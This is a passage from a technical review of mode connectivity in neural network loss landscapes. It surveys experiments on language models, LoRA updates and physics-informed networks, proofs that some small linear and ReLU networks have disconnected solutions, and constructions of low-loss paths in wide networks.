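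One more straight segment, from the last saved network to the target, closes the gap. Yao and colleagues found that the diffusion model's loss on this segment peaked at 0.038, compared with 0.034 on the rest of the path, even though the two networks were almost parallel in weight space. I would count this as a complete path with a slightly higher peak.

The NanoCLIP result is weaker because it does not cover the last segment of the path, from the final saved network to the target. Yao and colleagues checked 20 points between every pair of consecutive saved networks and found that the maximum training loss rose by less than 5.3%, which rules out large spikes between them. The experiment therefore establishes a low-loss path from one NanoCLIP network to the neighbourhood of the other. The last segment probably has low loss too, but this needs to be measured, because loss rose on the diffusion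 model's last segment even though that was also close to the target.

### Language models that share a pretrained base

In 2022, Qin and colleagues ran an early test of mode connectivity in language models. They took copies of T5-base, which Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, and trained them further on two tasks, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In some copies they trained all the weights, and in others they trained only small added modules called adapters, which have about 2.4% as many trainable weights as the full model.

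Qin and colleagues evaluated 24 evenly spaced networks on each straight line and averaged the results over three runs. Performance barely dropped between copies of the pretrained model that had all their weights trained, even when different random noise was added to the pretrained weights before training. Between adapters with different random starts, performance dropped significantly in the middle of the line. A quadratic Bezier curve, trained with the same average-loss objective as for image classifiers, connected these adapters without a significant drop.

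They also split the training data for the sentence task into two non-overlapping halves and trained one copy on each. For both kinds of training, the loss still stayed low along the straight line between the copies. Connectivity therefore does not require the two models to have memorised the same examples. However, all the copies shared the same pretrained weights, so the experiment did not test paths between separately pretrained models.

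A larger version of the adapter experiment came in May 2026 from Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*. They used Qwen2.5 7B, a language model with about 7.65 billion weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable update to it:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has only eight columns and A has only eight rows. The two matrices together have far fewer entries than W₀. Training adjusts only A and B, in three kinds of layer.

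Dold and colleagues connect several LoRA updates in a row, each trained from its own random start on a question-answering or classification task. A Bezier segment with one or more control points joins each neighbouring pair, and the path can have a sharp corner where two segments meet. Each control point starts with a random LoRA matrix A and with B = 0, which gives exactly the pretrained model. The initial path therefore bends towards the pretrained model, whereas Garipov and colleagues start with a straight line.

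On the straight lines, training loss rose to a peak midway between each pair. Part of the reason lies in the product BA. Halfway between two updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, the model uses

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each update is scaled to a quarter of its full strength, and the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ combine matrices that were not trained together. Independent runs can also produce the same update from different matrices, because (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible 8 × 8 matrix G.

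The loss peaks are much smaller than those between separately trained image classifiers. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, averaging the predictions of five models along two straight lines gave a test loss of 0.111, compared with 0.131 for a single trained update. Two of the five models were the midpoints of the lines. If both midpoints had assigned equal probability to four answers, the averaged probability of the correct answer could not have exceeded 0.7, and the loss would have been at least 0.36.

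In the comparison of training loss along two-segment paths, curves between fixed ends reduced the barriers without removing them, although the abstract describes these curves as continuous low-loss valleys. The flattest paths came from training the ends together with the control points. This shows that flat curves exist among LoRA updates, but it does not connect two given solutions, because training can move the ends to wherever a flat path is easiest to find. Flatness on training data also did not consistently improve test results.

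Because only the updates differ, these experiments explore a small region around one pretrained model. The trainable control points of the curves have between 11 and 64 million entries in total, less than 1% of the number of frozen weights. Two solutions can also always be connected by shrinking B₁ to zero, which gives the pretrained model, then changing A₁ into A₂, which has no effect while B is zero, and finally growing B to B₂. The middle of this path is no worse than the pretrained model, which has already learned much of what the task requires. By contrast, the similar path through zero weights between image classifiers passes through a network that performs at chance. The results are useful for combining fine-tuned models, but are weak evidence about whether separately pretrained language models are connected.

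### Language models trained from scratch

The closest result is in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), by Zhang, Kim and colleagues. They pretrained models with the GPT-2 design, a language model design from 2019, some with the AdamW optimiser and others with Muon. The straight line between two trained models had a substantial loss barrier, but they found low-loss paths between two AdamW models, two Muon models, and one of each.

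Zhang and colleagues also compared the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. AdamW produced matrices with a few unusually large singular values, while Muon kept them closer together. This pattern stayed the same along a path between models trained with the same optimiser, and changed gradually along a path between models trained with different ones. Merging models trained with different optimisers sometimes improved performance on data unlike the training text.

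The barrier on the straight line shows that the GPT-2 models are not close together in weight space, but it does not show that they started from different random weights. Kwok and colleagues produced such barriers by changing a single weight early in training. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current language models.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tests straight lines between transformers in which some or all layers start from different random weights. Straight lines usually worked when only the attention layers or the first transformer layer started from new random weights. When the whole model did, they worked only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, including One Billion Word, the paper reports barriers even after trying many orderings of the attention heads and many seeds. These results do not show whether a curve would work.

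Tian and colleagues used Low-Loss Path Finding to connect small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97 from different random weights. They did the same with networks trained on powers instead of sums. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a low-loss path between two language models with billions of weights that were pretrained separately from different random starts. One likely reason is that finding even a quadratic curve takes about as much computation as another pretraining run.

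### Networks that solve physical equations

A physics-informed neural network takes a position as input and outputs a physical quantity at that position, such as temperature. Its loss measures how badly the output violates a known equation, so training needs no labelled examples. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* searches for quadratic Bezier curves between such networks on two problems. Each problem has two versions of the loss, one based on the squared error in the equation and the other on the energy of the physical system.

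The easier problem is the equation u″(x) + f(x) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u equal to zero at both ends. For each version of the loss, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trained two networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, starting from different random weights. The straight line between the two networks had a high barrier, but a trained curve with one control point had almost none. They tried only one pair for each loss.

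In the harder problem, a network with 775 weights predicts how far each point of a rubber-like disc moves when a force twists it. The search for a control point often failed to converge. It succeeded only when the two networks started from nearly the same weights, with the second network's starting weights made by adding random noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the first's. With more noise, the search failed. When it succeeded, the straight line between the trained networks still crossed a barrier, which the curve avoided.

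The search starts from the straight line, which passes through networks that turn parts of the disc inside out. This is physically impossible and makes the energy undefined, because the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard replaced the negative numbers with a tiny positive constant to keep the loss finite, but in the affected regions the loss no longer properly guides the optimiser in repairing the deformation. They leave open whether the search failed or no low-loss path exists. The first explanation seems quite plausible given the starting point, but a network with only 775 weights also has much less room for a path around a barrier than the image classifiers do.

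## Small networks whose solutions no path connects

The search found no low-loss path between the two disc networks, but one may still exist. For smaller networks, a proof can settle whether there is such a path. The usual approach is to find a set of weights that every path between the two solutions must cross, and to show that the loss is high everywhere on that set.

The simplest case is the two-weight loss (ab − 1)². Every path between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), including any Bezier curve, crosses a = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss on the straight line between the solutions never exceeds 1, so the lowest possible barrier is exactly 1.

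### A second hidden neuron

Adding a second hidden neuron removes this barrier. The network becomes y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x = (a·b)x, where a = (a₁, a₂) contains the neurons' incoming weights and b = (b₁, b₂) their outgoing weights. The loss is (a·b − 1)². The old solutions become a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0), with the second neuron unused.

The path a = b = (cos s, sin s), with s running from 0 to π, joins the solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0). Since a·b = cos² s + sin² s = 1, the loss is zero along the whole half circle. At s = π/2 the weights are a = b = (0, 1), so the second neuron produces the entire output and the first neuron's weights can change sign without raising the loss.

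A quadratic Bezier curve can only approximate the half circle. With the control point a = b = (0, 2) and u = 2t − 1, the curve is a = b = (−u, 1 − u²), which gives

a·b − 1 = −u²(1 − u²).

The loss is about 0.035 at t = 0.25 and peaks at 0.0625 near t = 0.15 and t = 0.85. Moving the control point to (0, 2.2) lowers the peak to about 0.043, and no other control point gives a lower peak. Searching only quadratic curves would therefore suggest a barrier between two solutions that a zero-loss path connects.

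A polygonal chain with four bends has no barrier at all:

1. Move a from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so the output does not change.
2. Move b from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both neurons now have the same incoming weight, so only the sum of b₁ and b₂ matters, and it stays at 1.
3. Move a from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The first neuron's outgoing weight is now zero.
4. Move b from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). With a = (−1, 1), the product a·b stays at 1.
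5. Move a from (−1, 1) to (−1, 0).

### Linear networks with square weight matrices

Wider layers helped here, but width makes no difference in a family of networks described in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025). These are linear networks, which apply no nonlinear function between layers, so l layers turn the input X into W_l···W₂W₁X. The weight matrices, X and the target output Y are all h × h, and X and Y are invertible.

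The loss is zero exactly when W_l···W₁ = YX⁻¹. Since YX⁻¹ is invertible, its determinant is not zero. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so every weight matrix in a zero-loss solution must also have a nonzero determinant. Determinants change continuously along a path and cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the sign of each matrix's determinant is fixed along any zero-loss path.

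The determinants of the first l − 1 matrices can each be positive or negative, and the required product then fixes the last matrix, so there are 2^(l−1) patterns of signs. Any two invertible matrices whose determinants have the same sign can be joined by a path of invertible matrices, so each pattern corresponds to one connected set. Two layers give two sets and ten layers give 512, for any h. Increasing h does not connect the sets because the input and output widen along with the hidden layers, which leaves no spare neuron. For h = 1 and l = 2, the two sets are the two branches of the hyperbola.

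Zhao and colleagues also add a skip connection, which carries the input past the first two layers, as in a residual network. With 1 × 1 weights and X = Y = 1, the solutions of the three-layer network without the skip satisfy w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂). The axes, where w₁ or w₂ is zero, divide the (w₁, w₂) plane into four quadrants, and each quadrant gives one connected set of solutions. With the skip, the condition becomes w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, or w₃ = 1/(1 + w₁w₂), which is defined except on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1. The hyperbola divides the plane into three regions, one between its branches and one beyond each branch, so there are three connected sets. Two of the original four sets merge because w₁ can now pass through zero while the input still reaches the last layer.

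Zhao and colleagues prove this only for 1 × 1 weights. For 2 × 2 or larger matrices, the skip connection reduces the number of sets from four to two. When X is the identity matrix, the solutions are those where W₂W₁ + I is invertible. The sign of this matrix's determinant cannot change along a path of solutions. But for either sign, W₁ can become singular (have determinant zero), so the sign of its own determinant no longer separates solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may help explain why residual networks work well, but their proof covers only a tiny linear network.

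### Repair by permutation

Reordering the neurons can bring two separated solutions into the same set. Swapping two hidden neurons swaps two rows of W₁, which flips the sign of its determinant. If two solutions of a two-layer network have W₁ determinants of opposite sign, swapping any two hidden neurons in one of them puts both solutions in the same set. The same method works for deeper networks, one hidden layer at a time. It requires at least two neurons per hidden layer, so it does not work for (ab − 1)².

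For example, suppose the network has to compute the matrix M = diag(−1, 1), which flips the sign of the first of two inputs. One solution has W₁ = I and W₂ = M, and another has W₁ = M and W₂ = I. The determinants of W₁ are 1 and −1, so no zero-loss path joins them. Swapping the two neurons of the first solution gives W₁ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with determinant −1. The matrices

W₁(θ) = [[cos θ, sin θ], [sin θ, −cos θ]], W₂(θ) = M·W₁(θ)

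then lead from the swapped solution at θ = 90° to the other solution at θ = 180°. Each W₁(θ) is its own inverse, so the product W₂W₁ equals M all the way.

The repair also implies that every solution has copies that no path connects it to. The original and swapped versions of the first solution compute the same function but lie in different sets. Zhao and colleagues add that two solutions in the same set may still be connected only by a long or complicated path.

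### How high the barrier is

The count of sets applies to weights with exactly zero loss, whereas mode connectivity allows a small barrier. For two layers and X = I, we can calculate the barrier's height. The loss is ‖M − W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the target M and W₂W₁.

Every path between the two sets passes through a point where W₁ is singular, which makes W₂W₁ singular too. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared distance from M to the nearest singular matrix is σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of M, the smallest factor by which M stretches any vector. The barrier is therefore at least σ².

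Some path reaches this bound. It first moves, at zero loss, to weights that handle each singular direction of M with a separate hidden neuron. The neuron for the weakest direction has incoming weight s and outgoing weight σs, and the path then moves s from 1 to −1. The loss during this move is σ²(1 − s²)², which peaks at σ² when s = 0. The lowest possible barrier is therefore exactly σ², which matches the barrier of 1 for (ab − 1)².

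The barrier is negligible when the target has a weak direction. For M = diag(1, 0.1), it is 0.01, compared with a loss of 1.01 for a network that outputs zero. For a 100 × 100 target with random entries of standard deviation 1, σ is typically around 0.1, so the barrier is again about 0.01, while the network that outputs zero has a loss of about 10,000. The solutions are still disconnected, but the barrier is too small to notice when measuring the loss along a path. The barrier matters when every direction of the target is strong, as in the sign-flipping example, where it is 1 and the network that outputs zero has a loss of 2.

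### The width condition for linear networks

*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* proves that every sublevel set of a linear network is connected when there is no penalty on the weights and every hidden layer is strictly wider than the smaller of the input and the output. Zhao and colleagues' count is consistent with this theorem because the hidden layers in their networks are exactly as wide as the input and the output, one neuron too narrow for the theorem to apply. Their summary of the theorem omits the width condition, which makes the two results seem to conflict.

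With h inputs and h + 1 hidden neurons, the extra neuron gives W₁ one more row than it has columns. The proof adds a column to make W₁ square, with the column's sign chosen so that the determinant is positive. Any two matrices W₁ can then be joined by a path without losing rank. In the example with two hidden neurons, this path is the half circle that turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) through the second dimension.

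*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) counts the separate sets of perfect solutions for layers of any width. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, including input and output. If the target matrix has rank r, there are 2^b sets, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. If its rank is lower, there is one set. For example, a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers of 10, 12 and 10 neurons has four sets for a target of rank 10 and one for a target of rank 9. The single set agrees with the barrier formula, because the smallest singular value of the rank-9 target is zero.

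### ReLU neurons that cannot swap roles

In networks with ReLU neurons, determinants don't determine whether a path connects two solutions, but swapping neurons causes the same kind of separation. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) has an example that is easy to check by hand. The network f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(v₁x) must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1.

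A ReLU neuron without a constant term is active for at most one of these two inputs, so fitting both takes a separate neuron for each. Either w₁ is positive and v₁ negative, or the reverse. To get from one arrangement to the other, w₁ must pass through zero. At that point only the second neuron can be active, so the output for one of the inputs is zero and the mean squared error is at least 0.5, even though the network has four weights and only two examples to fit. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* describes a similar case in which the inputs come from two tight clusters in a plane. Every path from a two-neuron network to a copy with its neurons swapped reaches an expected loss of at least 1/2.

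The same paper tested its path search on a network with three hidden ReLU neurons and 12 weights, which had to map each of three points to the next in a cycle. The search never connected the network to a copy with two neurons swapped. This doesn't prove that no path exists, because three examples with two outputs each put only six conditions on the 12 weights, which leaves plenty of room for a path that the search missed.

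*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) finds that, for one-dimensional inputs, the best solutions of a two-layer ReLU network form two separate connected sets when the network has two neurons and a single connected set when it has three or more. With a penalty on squared weights, the best solutions of a network with one or two neurons can instead be a finite number of isolated points. The penalty fixes the scale of each neuron's weights, so rescaling no longer produces a continuous family of equally good solutions.

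### The XOR network

Draxler and colleagues use the XOR function to explain how a third neuron helps. XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network that computes it is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The two hidden neurons, A and B, have outgoing weights 1 and −2. In the swapped solution, A has B's original incoming weights, constant term and outgoing weight. On any path between the two solutions, A's outgoing weight must pass through zero, and at that point B alone has to compute XOR.

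One ReLU neuron cannot do this. If its output on (0, 1) or (1, 0) is zero, the squared error on that example is 1. If both outputs are positive, its outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to at least as much, because the two pairs of inputs have the same sum, and the squared errors again total at least 1. A negative outgoing weight gives a larger error. The mean squared error over the four examples is therefore at least 0.25, which is the loss of a network that always outputs 0.5.

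A third neuron C, with outgoing weight zero at the start, makes the swap possible with no loss:

1. Give C the same incoming weights and constant term as B.
2. Shift the outgoing weight of −2 gradually from B to C. The two neurons have identical outputs, so the sum does not change.
3. Give B, whose outgoing weight is now zero, the incoming weights and constant term of A.
4. Shift the outgoing weight of 1 from A to B.
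5. Give A the incoming weights and constant term of C.
6. Shift the outgoing weight of −2 from C to A.

A and B have exchanged roles, and C is unused again. Draxler and colleagues note that a second hidden layer of two neurons would also allow a zero-loss path, so extra depth can replace extra width.

A weight penalty makes this path slightly less flat. If the penalty is λ times the sum of all squared weights, including constant terms, then C's incoming weights 1 and 1 and its constant term −1 add 3λ to the loss, or 0.000003 when λ is 10⁻⁶. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) mapped the minima of XOR networks with such a penalty and a different activation function, tanh. The number of separate minima grew quickly with the number of hidden neurons, and paths over saddle points joined the minima. At λ = 10⁻⁶, with three or more neurons, all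 the plotted minima fitted the four examples accurately. The best two-neuron solution, padded with unused neurons to make a network of N neurons, was a saddle point with N − 2 independent downhill directions. Extra neurons can therefore increase the number of minima while making it easier to move between them.

### A counterexample with spare neurons

In the examples so far, the separated networks had no spare neurons. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang et al., 2019) shows that adding spare neurons does not always connect the solutions. For any width h, the paper constructs a dataset that a network with two hidden neurons can fit perfectly. A two-layer ReLU network with h hidden neurons can also fit it perfectly, but some of its perfect solutions are not connected by any zero-loss path.

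Each example has h + 2 inputs. The examples fall into four groups, and i is the position of an example in the whole list.

| Group | Inputs 1 and 2 | The other h inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i and i − 1 | one is 1, the rest are −1 | 1 |
| 2 | i and i − 1 | one is 1, the rest are 0 | 1 |
| 3 | one is −1, the other is 0 | all 0 | 0 |
| 4 | both 0 | one is −1, the rest are 0 | 0 |

The position of the 1 or −1 among the other h inputs cycles through all h places, and groups 1, 2 and 4 each have more than h examples. (The formula printed in the appendix also puts the −1 entries of group 1 into group 2, but the proof needs zeros there.)

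Two quite different networks fit this data exactly. The first uses two neurons to output ReLU(input 1) − ReLU(input 2), which is i − (i − 1) = 1 in groups 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere. Its other h − 2 neurons have outgoing weight zero. The second uses all h neurons, each with outgoing weight 1, to sum the ReLUs of the h inputs other than inputs 1 and 2.

The lowest outgoing weight is −1 in the first network and 1 in the second, so on any path between them it must at some point be exactly zero. At that point, at most h − 1 neurons contribute to the output, and none of them has a negative outgoing weight. Such a network cannot fit the data, for the following reasons:

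1. The labels in groups 3 and 4 are zero. Without negative outgoing weights, the neurons' contributions cannot cancel, so every contributing neuron must output zero on these examples. An example with −1 in input j and zeros elsewhere then requires the neuron's incoming weight from input j to be zero or positive. This covers every input.
2. Group 2 contains two examples that are h places apart. They agree on the last h inputs, but inputs 1 and 2 are larger in the later example. A neuron with a positive weight from input 1 or 2 would output more on the later example, and no other neuron would output less. Both labels are 1, so the weights from inputs 1 and 2 must be zero.
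3. Suppose that a neuron has positive weights from two of the remaining inputs, p and q. On an example in group 2 with a 1 in input p, it outputs its weight from p. On the matching example in group 1, input q is −1, so it outputs less. No neuron outputs more in group 1 than on the matching example in group 2, so the total would be lower in group 1, although both labels are 1. Each neuron can therefore respond to only one input.
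4. There are h inputs to cover and at most h − 1 neurons. For at least one input, the examples with a 1 in that place get an output of 0 instead of 1.

No choice of path can make the barrier arbitrarily small either. The outputs that these restricted networks can produce on the training examples form a closed set that does not contain the correct labels, so every such output is at least some fixed positive distance from the labels.

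Reordering the neurons doesn't help either, because it only changes the order of the outgoing weights. Widening the network does help if the dataset stays fixed. With h + 2 neurons, both solutions fit side by side in one network, and shifting the outgoing weights from one to the other keeps the output correct. The counterexample works at every width only because its dataset grows with the network. It needs at least 3h + 6 examples, so it does not conflict with the theorems in the next section, which guarantee a path when a layer has more neurons than there are training examples.

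### Which obstacles affect trained networks

Separate SGD runs can end on opposite sides of the separation between swapped copies. Initial weights are usually independent draws from the same distribution, so a starting point and its copy with two neurons swapped are equally likely. Training both on the same batches gives solutions that differ only by that swap. In a square linear network with at least two neurons per layer, a successful run is equally likely to end in any of the 2^(l−1) sets, so two successful runs of a three-layer network end in the same set a quarter of the time. Two successful runs of the two-neuron ReLU network that has to output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1 end on opposite sides of the barrier half the time.

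In the ReLU examples, the barriers are large, at least 0.5 and 0.25, but adding one spare neuron removes them. Image classifiers have dozens or hundreds of neurons or channels per layer, so some are likely to be nearly redundant. I expect disconnected solutions mainly in networks that are barely large enough for their task, such as the small networks used for physical equations.

Training can also get stuck on the wrong side of a boundary and never reach a solution. For the loss (ab − 1)², gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² keeps its initial value. If b starts out larger in absolute value than a, it can never reach zero, so its sign is fixed. The same holds for the outgoing weight of a ReLU neuron, with a² replaced by the sum of its squared incoming weights. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) trained networks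 whose outgoing weights started with the wrong sign and could not change it. Even on the simple task of adding two numbers, the training loss stayed above a threshold. This does not show that solutions are disconnected, because a path between them need not follow gradient descent.

The counterexample with spare neurons is less likely to affect trained networks. One of its two solutions needs all h outgoing weights to be positive, but under the usual random initialization about half of them start negative. At width 20, only about one start in a million has no negative outgoing weight, although training can change some signs when the incoming weights are large enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues do not report training any networks on this dataset, so how often SGD finds either solution is unknown. They use the example to argue that mode connectivity cannot hold for all solutions, so an explanation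 of it has to rely on properties of the solutions that training finds.

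## Wide networks with spare neurons, where a path can be proved

In most of the small networks in the last section, one spare neuron was enough to remove the barrier, because it could take over another neuron's role. Proofs for larger networks extend this idea to half of the neurons. The path frees these neurons, builds the second solution in them, and then shifts the output to them from the other half.

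### Two safe moves

The path of Kuditipudi and colleagues consists of straight segments, and each segment makes one of two moves.

One move changes only the top-layer weights. With the other layers fixed, the output is linear in these weights, and squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so the loss is convex in these weights. The loss on a straight segment between two settings of these weights therefore never exceeds the higher of the losses at its ends.

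The other move changes only the incoming weights of idle neurons, meaning neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. Nothing an idle neuron computes reaches the output, so the loss does not change.

A straight line between two whole networks changes every layer at once, so neither argument covers it.

### Dropout stability

A solution is ε-dropout stable if, for every hidden layer i, we can silence at least half of the neurons in each hidden layer from i upward and multiply the outputs of the rest by some factor r without raising the loss by more than ε. Only one choice of neurons has to work for each i. Training with dropout makes a solution more likely to be dropout stable, but the definition does not require it.

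Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that if two solutions A and B of a ReLU network are both ε-dropout stable, some path joins them on which the loss never exceeds

max{L(A), L(B)} + ε.

The barrier is therefore at most ε. For convolutional networks, the same argument works with whole channels in place of neurons.

### A four-neuron example

The two-neuron ReLU network that must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1 has solutions with a barrier of at least 0.5 between them. With four neurons, we can follow the proof by hand. Solution A has incoming weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and outgoing weights (0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5). Solution B has incoming weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) and outgoing weights all equal to 0.5. Both fit the two examples exactly. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, all the incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero and the mean squared error is 1.

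Keeping neurons 1 and 2 of solution A and multiplying their outgoing weights by 1.6 gives 1.2 and 0.8. The outputs are then 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.04. Keeping neurons 3 and 4 of solution B and doubling them gives a perfect fit. The path has five segments:

| Segment | Incoming weights at its end | Outgoing weights at its end | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the output onto neurons 1 and 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.04 |
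| 2. Rewire the idle neurons 3 and 4 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.04 |
| 3. Move the output onto neurons 3 and 4 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.04 |
| 4. Rewire the idle neurons 1 and 2 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 5. Spread the output over all four | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The barrier is 0.04, exactly as the theorem allows, but it can be avoided here. Neurons 1 and 3 of solution A are identical, and so are neurons 2 and 4, so shifting outgoing weight within each pair gives (1, 1, 0, 0) while the loss stays at zero. Dropout stability doesn't cover this option because it only allows rescaling all the kept neurons by a common factor.

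The example is also easy because the two solutions keep neurons in different positions. When the positions overlap, the path must also move some neurons to other positions in the layer, using idle neurons as in the XOR swap.

### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the neurons to be removed from the first hidden layer still feed the working neurons of the second. Cutting those connections directly would change the inputs of a nonlinear layer, where the loss is not convex. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by using the spare half of the second layer as a temporary copy. With two hidden layers, emptying half of each takes six segments:

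1. Move the top-layer weights so that only the kept half of the second layer contributes, multiplied by r.
2. Rewire the idle half of the second layer into a copy of the kept half that takes input only from the kept half of the first layer.
3. Move the top-layer weights onto the copy. The network now uses half of each hidden layer, and dropout stability limits its loss.
4. Rewire the kept half of the second layer, which is now idle, to match the copy.
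5. Move the top-layer weights back. The two halves are identical, so the loss does not change.
6. Set the incoming weights of the unused halves of both layers to zero.

Joining two half-empty networks takes eight more segments. Three of them load the second network into the free half, switch the output over, and clear the first network. The other five put the neurons in the right positions. The whole path has 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 segments. Each additional layer of weights adds four segments at each end, so a network with eleven, such as VGG-11, needs up to 84 segments.

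### Noise-stable networks

A stronger assumption shortens the path to ten segments. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a network ε-noise stable, for

ε = β·c·d^(3/2)·max‖f(x)‖ ÷ (√h · min μᵢμᵢ→),

if it also satisfies some conditions on width and smoothness. Here d is the number of layers, h is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, max‖f(x)‖ is the largest output on the training examples, and β limits how fast the loss changes with the output. The constant c measures how much the ReLUs shrink the signal. The "cushion" μᵢ compares the size of layer i's output on real data with an upper limit set by the size of its weights, and μᵢ→ does the same for the layers after it. Large cushions mean that the signal passes through the network much better than random noise does.

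In such a network, removing random neurons barely changes the output of any intermediate layer, whereas dropout stability only limits the change in the final loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that the loss along the straight line from the network to some thinned version, with at least half of the neurons idle, stays within about ε of the original loss, up to logarithmic factors. The full path has ten segments, with one at each end in place of the emptying procedure and eight joining the thinned versions. If the cushions stay the same, making every layer four times as wide halves the proof's bound on the barrier.

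If a much narrower network can solve the task, the path needs to free only enough neurons to hold that network. It goes from A to the narrow network and then to B in 13 segments. Removing only a fraction p of the neurons multiplies the allowed rise in loss by √p, but the loss on the path can be as high as the narrow network's.

### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

Kuditipudi and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers of 32 channels on MNIST, without dropout. When they removed a random half of the channels, the best of 20 tries usually kept the loss fairly low, and keeping more than half of the channels worked better. The loss also stayed low along the straight line from a trained network to a version with a fifth of its channels removed.

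One experiment used VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout on whole channels. The training loss stayed fairly low along a 13-segment path between two of these networks, while on the straight line between them the loss rose to 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. Networks trained without this dropout had similarly good noise-stability measurements in all but the first few layers.

The clearest success on CIFAR-10 comes from networks whose training encouraged the spare neurons that the proof assumes. The Bezier curve that Garipov and colleagues trained between two VGG-16 networks had no barrier in training loss and used one control point instead of 13 segments.

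In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) tested networks trained without dropout and found that they are often not dropout stable. Fully connected networks with two hidden layers needed about 2,000 neurons per layer to be dropout stable on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they were still far from stable with 3,000. Removing neurons near the output did little harm, but removing them from the first layers raised the loss a lot. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons each, the path of Kuditipudi and colleagues had a high loss.

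### Retraining the kept neurons

The solutions were connected anyway, and the same paper proves this under a weaker condition. For each hidden layer, at least half of the neurons are kept as training left them, and a new small network is trained from those neurons to the output, using the free neurons of the later layers. The same is done starting from the inputs. The loss on the path is then at most the highest loss among the two solutions and these retrained networks, plus an arbitrarily small amount. In the four-neuron example, retraining the outgoing weights finds (1, 1, 0, 0), which removes the barrier.

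With retraining, the bound came close to zero at about 200 neurons per layer on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. The constructed path between the networks with five hidden layers also had a loss close to zero. But this method is partly a search, like fitting a curve, because finding out whether the condition holds requires training the small networks. Nguyen and colleagues tried 20 random halves of each layer and trained a network on each.

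Another version of the theorem gives conditions under which retraining must succeed. For N training examples, the last two hidden layers must each have on the order of √N neurons, and the network's learned features must be varied enough. With the constants included, the width condition requires about 2,900 neurons in each of the two layers for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten outputs, if half of the last hidden layer is free. That is several times the 500 that sufficed in the experiment, but real networks can be that wide.

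### Paths from width alone

Two older routes make no assumption about how the solutions arose, and they pay for this in width.

*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the outgoing weights. With m hidden neurons and n inputs, it bounds the barrier by a constant times m^(−1/n). The bound holds because a wide layer contains neurons with almost parallel incoming weights, and merging two such neurons raises the loss only slightly. The number of directions to cover grows exponentially with n, so halving the bound takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 input values, 2ⁿ has 925 digits. The theorem shows that the barrier vanishes as m grows, but it can't explain low barriers in any network that people train.

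The other route depends on N, the number of training examples. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons and the later layers get steadily narrower. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowers the required width to N + 1.

The first layer has N + 1 neurons so that at least one is redundant. Each neuron produces a list of N outputs, one per training example, and among N + 1 such lists at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The path can therefore shift that neuron's outgoing weights onto the others without changing the network's output on any training example. The neuron is then idle, so its incoming weights can change to match those of a neuron in the target solution. Repeating this replaces the whole first layer at constant loss. After some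 preparation, the layers above receive linearly independent inputs for the N examples, and the 2019 theorem supplies the rest of the path.

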